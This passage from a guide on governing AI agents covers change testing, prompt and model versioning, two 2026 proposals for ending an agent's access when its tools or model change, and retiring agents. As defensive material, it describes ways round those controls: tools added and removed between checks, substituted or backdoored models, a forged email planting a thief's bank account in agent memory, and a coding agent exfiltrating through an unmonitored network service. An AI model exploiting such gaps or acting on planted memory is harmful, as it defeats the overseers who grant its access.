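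Nowicki ran both versions on 20 tickets, five for each team, with the right answers already marked. The old prompt got 19 right and the new one 17. The whole decline was in billing, where the new prompt got two right instead of four. The old prompt had already got all five of the platform team's tickets right, so the new rule had nothing to improve on this test. Someone who saw only the overall score of 85% might have found it acceptable.

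Five tickets per team are enough to explain the method but too few to rely on. A model can answer the same ticket differently on another day, so a difference of two tickets could be chance. A company with an agent that moves money would want hundreds of past cases, plus a few designed to make the agent fail. For the refund agent, these could include a customer who keeps insisting, a request for $10,000 and an email with a hidden instruction. The tests should record which calls the agent tries to make, because it could refuse in the chat after it has already sent the refund.

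OpenAI's experience is also a reason to test the final combination of changes, since each of its training changes had looked good separately. If a company changes an agent's prompt and model in the same week, successful tests of each change alone don't establish that the agent works with both.

Somebody should also compare the agent's permissions with its new work. A new tool may need a permission that the agent doesn't have. People more easily forget to remove a permission when the agent stops using the tool it came with. A prompt change can also make a permission unnecessary. If the support agent's new instructions tell it to pass all refunds to a colleague, its refund permission should be removed.

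Most companies will then want to try the new version on a small part of the work. If the agent has credentials, it makes sense to give the trial version its own identity, perhaps with a limit of $10 per refund instead of $50. The company can then compare the two versions in the logs and cut off the new one without stopping the old one, though it has one more identity to manage for a while. An even safer trial for the invoice agent would have the new version only list the payments it would make. Staff would compare the list with what the current agent pays, and give the new version permission to pay only once they are satisfied.

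The review also needs a named person who can reject the change, preferably someone other than its author. At xAI, the employee in February didn't ask anyone for approval. Software that blocks a prompt from being deployed without a recorded approval is a stronger safeguard than a rule that people must ask. OpenAI's staff did ask, but the testers who had doubts couldn't delay the launch. An agent's approver should be able to delay a release on a tester's impression alone, at least long enough to investigate it.

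Emergencies need a shorter procedure. OpenAI's late-night prompt update also changed a product that hundreds of millions of people used. A company can let one authorised person make such a change immediately, then run the full tests the next morning.

Finally, the company should test how to reverse a change before it needs to. Restoring an earlier prompt may take seconds if the old text is still available. Restoring a model can take a day, as it did for OpenAI, and the old version may no longer exist. The company should decide separately whether the restored agent automatically gets back all its old permissions.

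### Changed tools in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can use tools from MCP servers that a business connects itself. The business may not run those servers, so their developers can change a tool after an administrator has approved it. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of the available tools and the inputs they accept when an administrator first approves a server. Later changes don't apply until an administrator reviews and publishes them.

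To review changes, the administrator refreshes the list of tools. On the plans for large companies and universities, ChatGPT marks what has changed in existing tools and leaves new ones switched off. This avoids Cursor's mistake, because the approval covers the tool's definition as well as its name.

The snapshot can't freeze the program that runs on the other company's server. A tool called "look up order" that takes an order number may keep the same definition even after the server starts storing the customer's address as well. To detect that, a business would have to test what the tool does or control the server.

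If the live tool no longer fits the snapshot, the agent's calls may fail. That is safer than running an unreviewed tool, but OpenAI doesn't notify administrators that a tool needs review, and the error message doesn't suggest an update. The administrator will probably hear about it from an employee whose request has failed. Small additions, such as a new optional input, may not cause an error.

For other connected applications, administrators can choose in advance how ChatGPT treats new actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three settings, which enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. Some applications don't offer this choice. The default also depends on the customer's plan. When OpenAI moved its actions for Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides into a single Google Drive application, the actions were off by default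 for large companies and universities but on for smaller businesses.

These settings are separate from the permissions the outside service has granted. If an administrator switches off an action in ChatGPT, the consent already given to Google or Microsoft remains. A company that withdraws a tool after a bad review therefore has to check both places.

### Prompt versions at Anthropic

Anthropic runs agents for other companies through its Managed Agents service. Each time someone changes an agent's prompt, the service saves a new numbered version and keeps the old ones unchanged. Snowflake, a data company, offers similar fixed versions, according to its *Cortex Agent versioning*.

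Nowicki warns that Managed Agents has no built-in step for approving a saved version, and that any key for the company's workspace can be used to change an agent. If the company's own software requests an agent by its identifier alone, it gets the newest version the next time it starts a session. If it also gives a version number, it keeps getting that version until someone changes the number.

Nowicki advises using a fixed version number for all real work and requiring review before anyone changes it. Employees can then create as many trial versions as they like, but none handles customers until an approver changes the number. To go back, someone restores the old number. In the ticket example, this returned the billing score to four out of five.

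The version number doesn't fully describe what an agent can do, however. According to Anthropic's documentation, someone can change an agent's tools during a session without creating a new version, and can start a session with a different prompt or model than the saved one. An investigator who finds "version 1" in a log would also need a record of any such changes. Companies that rely on the version number for approval should restrict who can make these changes.

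A session's prompt and model can't change after it starts. This protects work in progress from a bad update but also limits a rollback. If the company finds a fault in version 2 and restores version 1, sessions that started under version 2 keep the faulty prompt until they end or somebody stops them.

### Models that change on the supplier's schedule

A company can usually decide when to change its own prompt, but it has less control over when its model changes. Suppliers retire old models, and some platforms move agents to newer ones automatically.

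In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, each agent starts with a default model, which Microsoft upgrades from time to time. A company can choose another model, but if that model becomes unavailable or an administrator switches it off, the agent falls back to the default. If an administrator blocks a model because of a security concern, the agents that use it therefore keep running on a model that nobody has tested them with, although the administrator may expect them to stop. Testing each important agent with the default as well would be sensible.

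Microsoft's notice about the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, gives a typical timetable. The German IT company itelio published a copy as itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*:

- From 30 April 2026, customers could test their agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or another supported model.
- On 30 May, Microsoft would begin moving the remaining agents to Sonnet 4.6.
- Administrators could postpone the move once, until 30 June. After that, Microsoft would move every agent still on the old model.

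In the notice, Microsoft told customers that their agents' configurations, connections and security controls would stay the same, but that responses might differ in tone, formatting or quality. A company's refund agent, for example, would have a different model making decisions under the old permissions. Microsoft advised customers to test their most important agents during the first month, but the procedure doesn't require a test, and an agent would move to the new model even if its owner missed the notice.

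A month may be enough to test one agent but not a few hundred, and model changes can come close together. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets companies create "declarative" agents by adding their own instructions to Microsoft's model. Microsoft planned to move these agents to GPT-5.1 in the second half of January 2026, according to a notice that itelio copied. It planned to move them to GPT-5.2 by late March, according to itelio's *Copilot extensibility*. A company that took six weeks to test its agents on GPT-5.1 would have had only a few weeks left before the move to GPT-5.2.

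Microsoft says Copilot Studio customers can switch an agent back to the retired model for only 30 days after an automatic upgrade, and only if they have turned on the setting that allows it. A fault that appears only in the invoice agent's quarterly accounts could be discovered after the old model is no longer available.

Companies that build their own agents on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can choose one of three policies for model upgrades. Azure can move the agent to a new model as soon as that model becomes the default, or wait until the current one expires. If the company opts out of automatic upgrades, requests to the retired model return errors until someone chooses a replacement.

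Opting out of automatic upgrades prevents an unreviewed model from taking over, but the agent stops if nobody moves it to a new model before the old one is retired. For example, Azure set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for two widely used versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the hosting company Private DevOps warned that applications without automatic upgrades would get errors after that date. As with heartbeats, the better choice depends on what the agent does. The invoice agent should stop if nobody has tested its next model, while an agent that only looks up opening hours can probably take the upgrade.

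Azure emails retirement notices to the owners and contributors of the company's cloud subscription. The person accountable for the agent may not be among them. The company therefore needs a list of which agents use which model, and someone has to pass the notice on. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. The company may then have no time for a full review, unless it has already tested the agent with a second model.

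## When a change should end an approval: two proposals from 2026

Numbered prompts and frozen tool lists help a company notice that an agent has changed, but somebody still has to decide how the change should affect its access. Two proposals from 2026 would have software enforce that decision. In one, an agent loses access as soon as its tools or model differ from the approved ones. In the other, whoever grants access also lists the kinds of change that may occur without ending it, and sets a limit that the access can never exceed.

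### A certificate tied to the agent's tools

If an agent that is allowed to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its credentials stay valid, because the systems that check them don't check which tools it has. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a capability-bound certificate to prevent it. The certificate identifies the agent, its certifier, and the provider and exact version of its model. It also sets limits, such as a maximum rate of calls, and covers a manifest of every tool the agent may use.

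Each manifest entry contains a tool's name, version, permissions and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the hash completely. If a tool's source code is available, the program hashes the code. For a closed tool, it can hash only the public description, meaning the name, the version and the format of requests and replies.

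The program then puts the entries in a standard order and hashes the whole list:

H = SHA-256(all manifest entries)

The agent gets access only while the hash of its current tools matches the hash in its certificate. After any mismatch, a person or an organisation has to authorise it again.

### Adding one tool

Suppose the company certifies the invoice agent with three tools, which read supplier emails, look up purchase orders and enter payments. The hash of this list begins with `7c1e`. In March a developer adds a fourth tool, a currency converter that calls an outside website, and that night the agent asks for access to the accounts:

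1. The gateway checks the signatures on the agent's certificate and on those above it, up to one the company trusts.
2. It hashes the agent's current list of four tools and gets a result that begins with `b204`.
3. The two hashes differ, so the gateway refuses the request.

If the hashes had matched, the gateway would also have checked whether the certificate allowed access to something as sensitive as the accounts, and whether anyone had revoked the certificate.

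The refusal stops all the agent's certified work, including looking up purchase orders, which has nothing to do with currencies. The support agent has its own certificate and keeps working. But if the invoice, support and search agents all use the same document reader, an update to that reader changes all three hashes, so all three agents stop even though nobody suspects any of them. The company can avoid this by certifying each agent for the new reader before moving it over, as long as the old and new versions can run side by side.

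Zhou leaves open whether the agent should regain access once the converter is removed. One of the paper's formal properties requires a mismatch to end access from then on, but the published procedure compares only the current tools with the certificate, so the agent would get its access back. An intruder could add a tool, use it and remove it between two checks. To prevent this, the gateway has to record the mismatch or revoke the certificate when it finds one.

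The gateway also needs an accurate list of the agent's tools. Kadaboina's *Anumati* (2026) proposes a similar fingerprint for agents that accept another service's terms of use, and acknowledges that the service can't verify the fingerprint because the calling agent reports it. A gateway that handles all the agent's tool calls has better information, since it can refuse any tool that isn't in the manifest.

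### Speed and attack tests

Checking the certificates took 97 microseconds on a laptop, and hashing a list of ten tools took about five more. With a signed log entry, the full set of checks added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call. Such calls usually take 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters.

Zhou also ran seven attacks against a group of five agents that used Anthropic's Claude models. The certificate checks caught five of them:

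- an added tool
- a tool with altered code
- a cheaper model in place of the certified one
- a sub-agent without a valid certificate
- a chain of delegations longer than the certificate allowed

A check of the log caught an altered record, and a rerun of the agent's work caught output that an attacker had substituted. Ordinary OAuth and a standard logging system caught none of the seven. Neither compares an agent's tools with an approved list, so this result confirms the gap that Zhou describes. It doesn't measure how well the certificates would resist an attacker who knew about them. Nine other tests checked only that the software rejected forged or altered records that Zhou had made.

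In 90 runs without an attack, the checks did not wrongly refuse any of the 630 tool calls. Any change to the tools causes a refusal by design, so the tools must have stayed the same in these runs. The result therefore does not measure how often harmless updates would stop an agent.

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 new certificates a year, and calls this negligible because signing one takes less than 100 microseconds. But if a person reviews each update for 15 minutes, the reviews take 130 hours a year for one agent. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically, or that accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. This saves most of that time, but nobody reviews the updates accepted this way, and a certificate that accepts a range of versions can't also specify the tool's exact code.

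### Checking which model produced an answer

The certificate specifies a model, but a company that uses a model over the internet can't see which one the supplier is running. Zhou proposes saving some of the agent's inputs, running them through the certified model again and comparing the answers. This works only if the model gives nearly the same answer to the same input each time.

To find out whether models do, Zhou sent repeated prompts to nine models from seven providers, with the randomness setting at zero. The main measure was the share of positions at which two answers had the same character. Two answers from the same model matched at 53.8% of positions on average, and answers from different models at 11.4%.

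| Model | Average match between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.8% |
| Grok 4 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.9% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the wide range is still a reason for caution. The measure is also crude, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character and makes two nearly identical answers look different. Even at the best threshold Zhou found, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percentage points. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, and a company would need many comparisons.

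Zhou calculates what many comparisons can establish. If a model passes all *n* checks on randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence the share of similar prompts on which it would fail is at most:

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 50 checks this is about 9%, and for 200 it is 2.3%. An invoice agent that handles 10,000 bills a year could pass 200 checks and still, within that limit, give a different answer on about 230 bills, and an attacker needs only a few of them.

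In a separate test, Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models. The reruns detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the training had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might avoid detection.

The agent's position in a workflow matters too. If the search agent uses a model that nobody can check by rerunning it, the company can still rerun the support agent and confirm that its answer follows from the passages it received, but it can't confirm that the search agent's certified model selected those passages.

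### A grant that survives listed changes

Instead of ending an approval whenever the tools change, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would let the person who grants access decide in advance which changes matter. Each grant has three parts:

- **The transition envelope** lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive.
- **The effect ceiling**, *B*, contains everything the agent could ever do under this grant. An effect is a type of action together with what it touches, such as a refund on a customer's order.
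- **The initial permissions**, *P₀*, are the part of the ceiling that the agent may use at the start.

A program outside the agent, called the monitor, enforces the grant. The agent's permissions can change as its work changes, but the monitor always applies the same rule:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

As in Muruaga's rule for handovers, the agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the proposal and the ceiling. Suppose a support agent's ceiling covers reading orders, emailing customers and refunding up to $50. It starts with permission to read orders and send emails. Later its software proposes adding refunds up to $50 and subscription cancellations. The rule allows the refunds but not the cancellations, which aren't in the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user could add them.

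The agent can always give up permissions. To gain one within the ceiling, it has to meet a condition in the grant, such as a good record on test cases. Zhang and Zhang accept such evidence for deciding how much of the ceiling an agent should use, but not for raising the ceiling. An agent can often produce its own test results, and so can an attacker who controls it. The company should assume, then, that a compromised agent could gain every permission within the ceiling, unless the condition requires something the agent can't supply, such as an employee's signature.

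They also point out that an agent's permissions will tend to rise to the ceiling, since evidence accumulates and nothing forces the agent to give any up. They suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. This reduces everyday exposure but doesn't lower the worst case, because the agent could earn those permissions again.

The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If the monitor observes any change that isn't on the list, it suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Undoing the change doesn't restore the grant, because the rule covers every change since the grant began. So an intruder who added a tool and then removed it would still trigger the suspension if the monitor noticed.

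A suspension applies to one grant. If the support agent has one grant for answering questions and another for refunds, a change of model could suspend the refund grant while the agent continues to answer questions. Zhou's certificate covers all the agent's tools, so to get the same result a company would have to give the agent two certificates, and probably split it into two agents.

### What the proof guarantees

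Zhang and Zhang prove a "non-amplification" theorem. However often an agent changes, all its protected effects stay within the ceilings that users have granted. The proof follows from a chain of inclusions, in which each set lies within the next:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling

It depends on four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect has to go through the monitor.
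2. A request includes everything the action will really do.
3. Every active permission, including any the agent passes to a sub-agent, stays within a ceiling that a user granted.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that may edit files and run tests but not use the network. Someone adds a network service to its configuration, and the agent's software loads it without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests in a way that sends the output to the new service. The monitor receives a request to run tests and allows it, and will do so every time the agent repeats the request.

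The theorem also covers each effect separately, so preventing harmful combinations of permitted actions still requires rules such as Muruaga's. It doesn't help anyone choose the ceiling either. Lowering the ceiling limits the damage an agent can do but makes it more likely that the agent will be stopped in the middle of legitimate work.

No experiment supports the proposal yet. Zhang and Zhang present it as a formal model and suggest testing it by changing agents in controlled ways during their tasks. Researchers would record how often old grants stay active, agents then exceed their original permissions, harmless changes cause a suspension, and users have to approve an agent again. Until someone runs these tests, it's unclear whether the second proposal would interrupt people less than the first.

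### Four changes under both proposals

The two proposals give different results for four ordinary changes.

| Change | Zhou's certificate | Zhang and Zhang's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a typo in the prompt | The agent continues | It continues if the envelope allows such corrections |
| The agent moves to a new model version | It stops until someone recertifies it | It continues if the envelope allows this kind of upgrade |
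| Someone adds a network tool | It stops until someone recertifies it | The monitor suspends the grant unless the envelope allows new tools, and the ceiling still limits what the agent can send |
| A coding agent moves from testing to deployment | It continues | The monitor suspends the grant unless the envelope allows the move |

Zhou's certificate has no field for the prompt, so correcting a typo in the prompt doesn't require a new approval, but neither does adding an instruction to pay every bill without checking it. Adding the prompt to the hash would catch that instruction, but correcting a typo would then require a new approval too. Surapani and colleagues describe a credential that depends on the prompt, the model, the tools and the agent's memory, so a change to any of them forces a new authorisation. Kadaboina's fingerprint also includes the prompt. The service can choose whether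 consent ends when its own terms change, when the agent changes, or in either case, but no setting ignores typos and still catches new instructions.

Under Zhang and Zhang's proposal, someone can allow corrections and exclude new instructions, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Changing "ask a manager about bills over $500" to "$5000" adds one character and may look like a correction, yet it lets the agent approve bills ten times as large without asking. A program could safely allow changes to spacing, but for most other edits, a company would need to have a person read the change or repeat a set of tests.

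Zhou's approach to a new model version is simple and probably right for an agent that makes payments, because a new model can behave differently on any task. It also requires new certificates for all agents on a retired model by the supplier's deadline. With Zhang and Zhang's envelope, a company could accept upgrades from the same provider for its document-search agent but not for its invoice agent. Neither the envelope nor the ceiling would catch an accepted upgrade that makes the refund agent too generous within its $50 limit.

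**The network tool.** Both proposals can stop the agent here. If the envelope allows new tools, an agent whose ceiling doesn't include outside transmissions still can't use the currency converter, though it may keep its other permissions. The company then only has to decide whether to allow the converter, and work on the invoices can continue in the meantime. This works only if the monitor controls the agent's network traffic, as the coding example shows.

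**Testing to deployment.** Suppose a coding agent uses one command-running tool first to test a program and then to release it to customers. The model, prompt and tools stay the same, so the manifest hash does too, but a mistake can do much more harm once customers use the program. Zhang and Zhang treat the move to deployment as a change in its own right. The monitor has to recognise it, which is easiest if releasing a program requires a distinct request, such as an update to a particular server. Zhou's certificate would also catch the move if the company gave the agent a separate deployment tool only after testing.

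### Changes that leave the fingerprint alone

An outside supplier can alter a service without changing its public description. The hash of a closed tool misses such a change, as do ChatGPT's frozen tool definitions. Zhou acknowledges the hash's limitation and suggests that rerunning the agent's work would reveal any alteration that affects its behaviour. But an order-lookup service that starts storing customers' addresses can return the same answers as before, so a rerun wouldn't detect the change. Zhang and Zhang list a changed tool as a reason to reconsider a grant, but their monitor can't classify a change it doesn't detect. The ceiling can limit what the agent sends to such a service, but not what the supplier does with it afterward.

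Zhou deliberately leaves out memory. An agent's tools determine what it can do and rarely change, while its memories influence what it chooses to do and change with each conversation. Ending an approval whenever an agent remembers something would make memory useless. But suppose the invoice agent reads a forged email and stores the note "Supplier has a new bank account, use it for all payments". Every later payment to that supplier then goes to a thief, even though the agent's tools and certificate haven't changed.

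Zhang and Zhang count text an agent has stored as a relevant change if it can guide the agent's later actions. They recommend recording where such text came from, restricting what the agent may store, and reviewing the stored text before actions with serious consequences. For the invoice agent, a sensible rule would bar it from using bank details from an email until an employee has confirmed them with the supplier.

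### Mistakes in classifying changes

Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change: the agent's instructions or model, its tools, its sub-agents, the stage of its task, the outside text it relies on, and the safeguards around it. They call this a checklist because one change can belong to several classes. The forged note about the bank account, for example, is both outside text and a new instruction. If the envelope allows new memories but not new instructions, the result depends on which label the monitor applies. It is safer to let the agent continue only if the envelope allows every class the change fits.

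Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, one change might add a software library that can use the network, and the next might edit a configuration file to switch it on. An envelope that allows both kinds of change would let the agent reach the network without a review. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. For now, they propose estimating, before each action, everything the agent could then do, and refusing the action if any of that might fall outside the ceiling. An estimate cautious enough to be safe will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

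Changes to safeguards, such as the agent's approval step or log, need the strictest treatment. If the agent can switch these off itself, the proof no longer applies, so Zhang and Zhang would refuse access after any such change unless someone with higher authority made it.

A company could combine the two proposals. The manifest hash is an easy and reliable way to detect that a tool has changed, and the envelope can then determine whether the agent continues. For example, a new version of the document reader could pass automatically if it comes from the usual supplier and needs no new permission, while a new network tool would suspend the grant. This should require fewer reviews than hashing alone, but somebody has to write the rules and accept that some of them will be wrong.

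### Asking what the approval relied on

A more recent proposal, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), would avoid some of this sorting by recording why the company trusted the agent. It links each permission to the evidence for it, such as test results, and to the conditions under which that evidence applies. After a change, software finds the affected evidence and reduces the agent's permissions only if the remaining evidence no longer supports them. New evidence can restore or expand the permissions, again within a fixed ceiling.

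This also covers cases where the agent stays the same but the conditions around it change. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions. When prices swing violently, those tests no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or let it only make recommendations.

Each change to the agent's permissions increases a version number. Suppose the agent queues an order under version 41, and the system then lowers the agent's limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the final check, the gateway refuses it and requires a new decision. The invoice agent's queued $8,000 payment needed the same kind of late check.

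Shajari tested the system in simulated trading scenarios, where it reduced and restored permissions and rejected outdated orders as intended. These tests show that the software follows its rules in one field, but they don't show that the rules prevent harm. Someone also has to record which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody records that an agent's trading tests assumed a calm market, the agent will keep its full permissions in a turbulent one.

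### Laws that approve changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem with products that change after approval. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must assess a high-risk AI system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the legal requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count.

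The planned changes resemble Zhang and Zhang's envelope, but the Act is more lenient about unplanned ones. Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends a grant after any change not on the list, while the Act lets a provider correct an unforeseen typo without a new assessment, as long as the correction doesn't affect compliance or the system's purpose. The provider makes that judgement, and can make the same mistakes as in classifying changes.

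These rules don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that other EU laws already regulate. The first date would normally apply to an agent that screens job applicants. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company could set its own rules.

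Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device makers to get approval for future changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for the device. The FDA asks for a description of each change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new application.

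A company could usefully borrow the testing requirement. Zhang and Zhang's envelope defines which changes are allowed without ending a grant, but it doesn't require each change to pass a test first. For the refund agent, the company could allow a new version of the same model only if it correctly decides at least 98% of 500 past cases and refuses every test request for $10,000. If the new version fails, the agent keeps the old model and its refund permission while someone investigates.

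## Retiring or replacing an agent

If an agent's new model fails its tests and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one, the company may decide to retire the agent. Retiring it takes longer than cutting off its access in an emergency, because someone has to find everything the agent used, started or stored, and other agents may still need some of it.

### What prompts a retirement

Suppose the company put the invoice agent back into use after the false payments, and the employee who owns it leaves in March. At the next access review, nobody else in the finance department is willing to take responsibility for the agent, and the company has already bought a newer one for the same job.

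*Agent Decommissioning*, an online guide to governing agents, lists these triggers:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The business no longer needs the agent | Ordinary retirement |
| A new agent replaces it | Move the work, then retire the old agent |
| It has broken a compliance rule | Suspend it immediately, then retire it |
| There has been a security incident | Suspend it, investigate, then retire it |
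| Its owner has left | Find a new owner or retire it |
| It has been inactive for more than 90 days | Review whether to retire it |

A company could add a failed reapproval, and suspend the affected permissions while someone looks for a fix.

An owner's departure is the easiest trigger to automate, because the personnel system already records it. The company should name a new owner before it closes the old owner's account, because an agent that depends on that account may stop without warning. South recommends automating these transfers instead of tying an agent's management to one employee.

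Expiry dates end a forgotten agent's access without anyone having to find the agent. For example, the invoice agent's permissions could end on 30 June unless its owner renews them. An agent that people still need can also stop working this way, so renewal reminders should go to a second person as well as the owner.

Inactivity is a less reliable sign. An agent that prepares the annual accounts may be idle for eleven months, so a reviewer should disable an idle agent before anyone deletes it. If somebody still needs the agent, they will complain, and an administrator can enable it again. An abandoned agent can also look busy. Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives the example of a trial agent whose identity, tool connections and nightly task stay active for months after the company drops it. A 90-day inactivity rule would miss that agent because it runs every night.

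In a periodic review, the reviewer therefore has to check whether anyone uses the agent's results, as well as when it last ran. The reviewer can also compare the agent's permissions with the calls in its log and ask the owner to confirm each permission. Quarterly reviews seem reasonable for an agent that enters payments, and yearly ones for an agent that looks up opening hours.

### How many companies have a procedure

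Many organisations don't seem to have a formal process for retiring agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that only 21% had one and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents completely. By comparison, 68% reviewed their agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented what the agents were for.

The alliance collected 418 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing agents, paid for the study and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

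In the survey, 82% of enterprises reported discovering previously unknown agents during the past year. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in its press release that 82% have unknown agents, but a company that searches thoroughly would also report discovering some. The figure on retirement is easier to interpret, though a company without a formal process may still retire some agents properly.

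An earlier survey had similar results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, more than 16% didn't track when people created them, and 24% took over a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak. The security company Oasis paid for the survey, which had 383 responses from August and September 2025. The two surveys have the same publisher and similar sponsors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

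### The order of the steps

For the invoice agent, the company could proceed like this:

| Step | What the company does | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List dependants | Finds the people and programs that rely on the agent | It would otherwise discover them when they failed |
| 2. Stop new work | Switches off the nightly schedule and sends suppliers' emails elsewhere | The list of unfinished work would otherwise keep growing |
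| 3. Settle or transfer pending work | Finishes, cancels or reassigns each open bill | The agent may need its access to finish or cancel something |
| 4. Revoke credentials and grants | Cancels keys, tokens and permissions | The identity record still shows which ones belong to the agent |
| 5. Delete the identity | Removes the agent's record | Nobody can then attach a new key to it |
| 6. Remove outside connections | Checks each service for leftover entries and logins | The deletion may not have reached them |
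| 7. Test | Tries the old credentials | A success message doesn't prove that access has ended |

*Decommissioning AI Agents*, a guide from the vendor Kovrr, recommends a similar order, but adds redirecting any requests that still arrive before revoking the agent's credentials. For example, if a supplier keeps sending bills to the old agent's address, somebody has to receive them.

If an attacker may control the agent, the company revokes the agent's credentials first. An employee or another agent then settles the pending work with separate access.

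**Dependants.** To find what depends on an agent, the company can start with the agent's registration. Surapani and colleagues recommend that it list the agent's owner, operator, permitted users and tools, memory stores, sources of documents and right to create sub-agents. This mostly covers what the agent uses, so the company also has to search its logs for what uses the agent, preferably over a full year to include work on the annual accounts. The company might find a monthly report that reads the agent's table of payments, or a delivery company's system that notifies the agent when goods arrive.

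The search agent is on the list too. If it needs approval from both the invoice agent and the support agent to read confidential contracts, the company has to name another approver before retiring the invoice agent.

The company needs evidence that no queue or scheduled job can still act on the old agent's authority, but this doesn't show that the old agent's work is complete. Zhu and Wang distinguish the two because an agent may have lost all its authority while half of a batch of bills is still unpaid. The finance department should therefore record who now has each open bill.

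In South's procedure, the company's central login system deletes the agent's identity record, ideally in response to a SCIM DELETE request. The experimental extension to SCIM calls this record an `AgenticIdentity`, and it can include the agent's owners and group memberships. Deleting the record also invalidates the credentials associated with it. The login system then notifies the other services, which should remove the agent's identifier from their access lists and transfer or shut down anything the agent owns.

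A separate revocation step is still worthwhile because the login system may not have a record of every credential, such as an API key for an outside website. The company should also save a copy of the identity record before requesting its deletion. It should never give the same identifier to another agent, because a service that missed the deletion would apply the old agent's permissions to the new one.

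Shutting down an agent's servers doesn't withdraw the permissions people have granted it elsewhere. Context.ai's *Security Update* describes how the company closed the cloud environment behind a consumer AI product after a break-in. The company later learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens, and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account. A company in Vercel's position can't rely on the product's maker to end the connection, so it has to check its own list of connected applications.

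After the company revokes the agent's access, someone tries its old key, refresh token and access token on a harmless request, such as reading a test record, to confirm that they no longer work. This requires a copy of each credential, so the company shouldn't destroy the last copies until the test is over. If the company has several gateways, the tester should repeat the test at each one. Afterward, an alert on any use of the agent's old identifier can reveal a forgotten program or a thief.

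### What to keep, transfer and delete

| Item | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Logs of payments and tool calls | Keep for as long as the company's rules require |
| Approvals, test results, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools | Keep with the logs |
| Record of the retirement, with the reason, date and person responsible | Keep |
| Contracts, bills and other business files | Transfer to a new owner |
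| Notes in the agent's memory | Transfer what an employee has checked, and delete the rest |
| Summaries, search indexes and saved plans made from those notes | Delete or rebuild |
| Keys and tokens | Destroy after the test |

The memory needs the most attention. If the invoice agent once stored a forged note about a supplier's new bank account, copying its memory to the new agent would also copy the false account number. Deleting the note may not be enough, because a summary or search index can contain the same number. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists these copies among the things to trace, along with skills, cached plans and files shared with other agents. It recommends isolating suspect material after an incident and recording where it came from before anyone deletes it, because investigators may need it.

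For the same reason, whoever deletes something should record the deletion. *Governable Individuals* (2026), an article about robots that keep learning, calls removal without a record worse than no removal, because it destroys the evidence of a bad rule when people most need it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise requires the software to report an agent's final state when it shuts the agent down. If the logs contain personal data, the company must also check how long it may keep them.

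In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) proposes a more demanding procedure for AI systems that make decisions about people. Its 13 steps include a signed authorisation for the withdrawal, an archive of the system's outputs and decisions, and a named officer responsible for any remaining harm. One of Frimpong's cases is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many were still waiting for compensation after the system was no longer in use. Without records of the old decisions, such families would find it hard to prove their claims for compensation.

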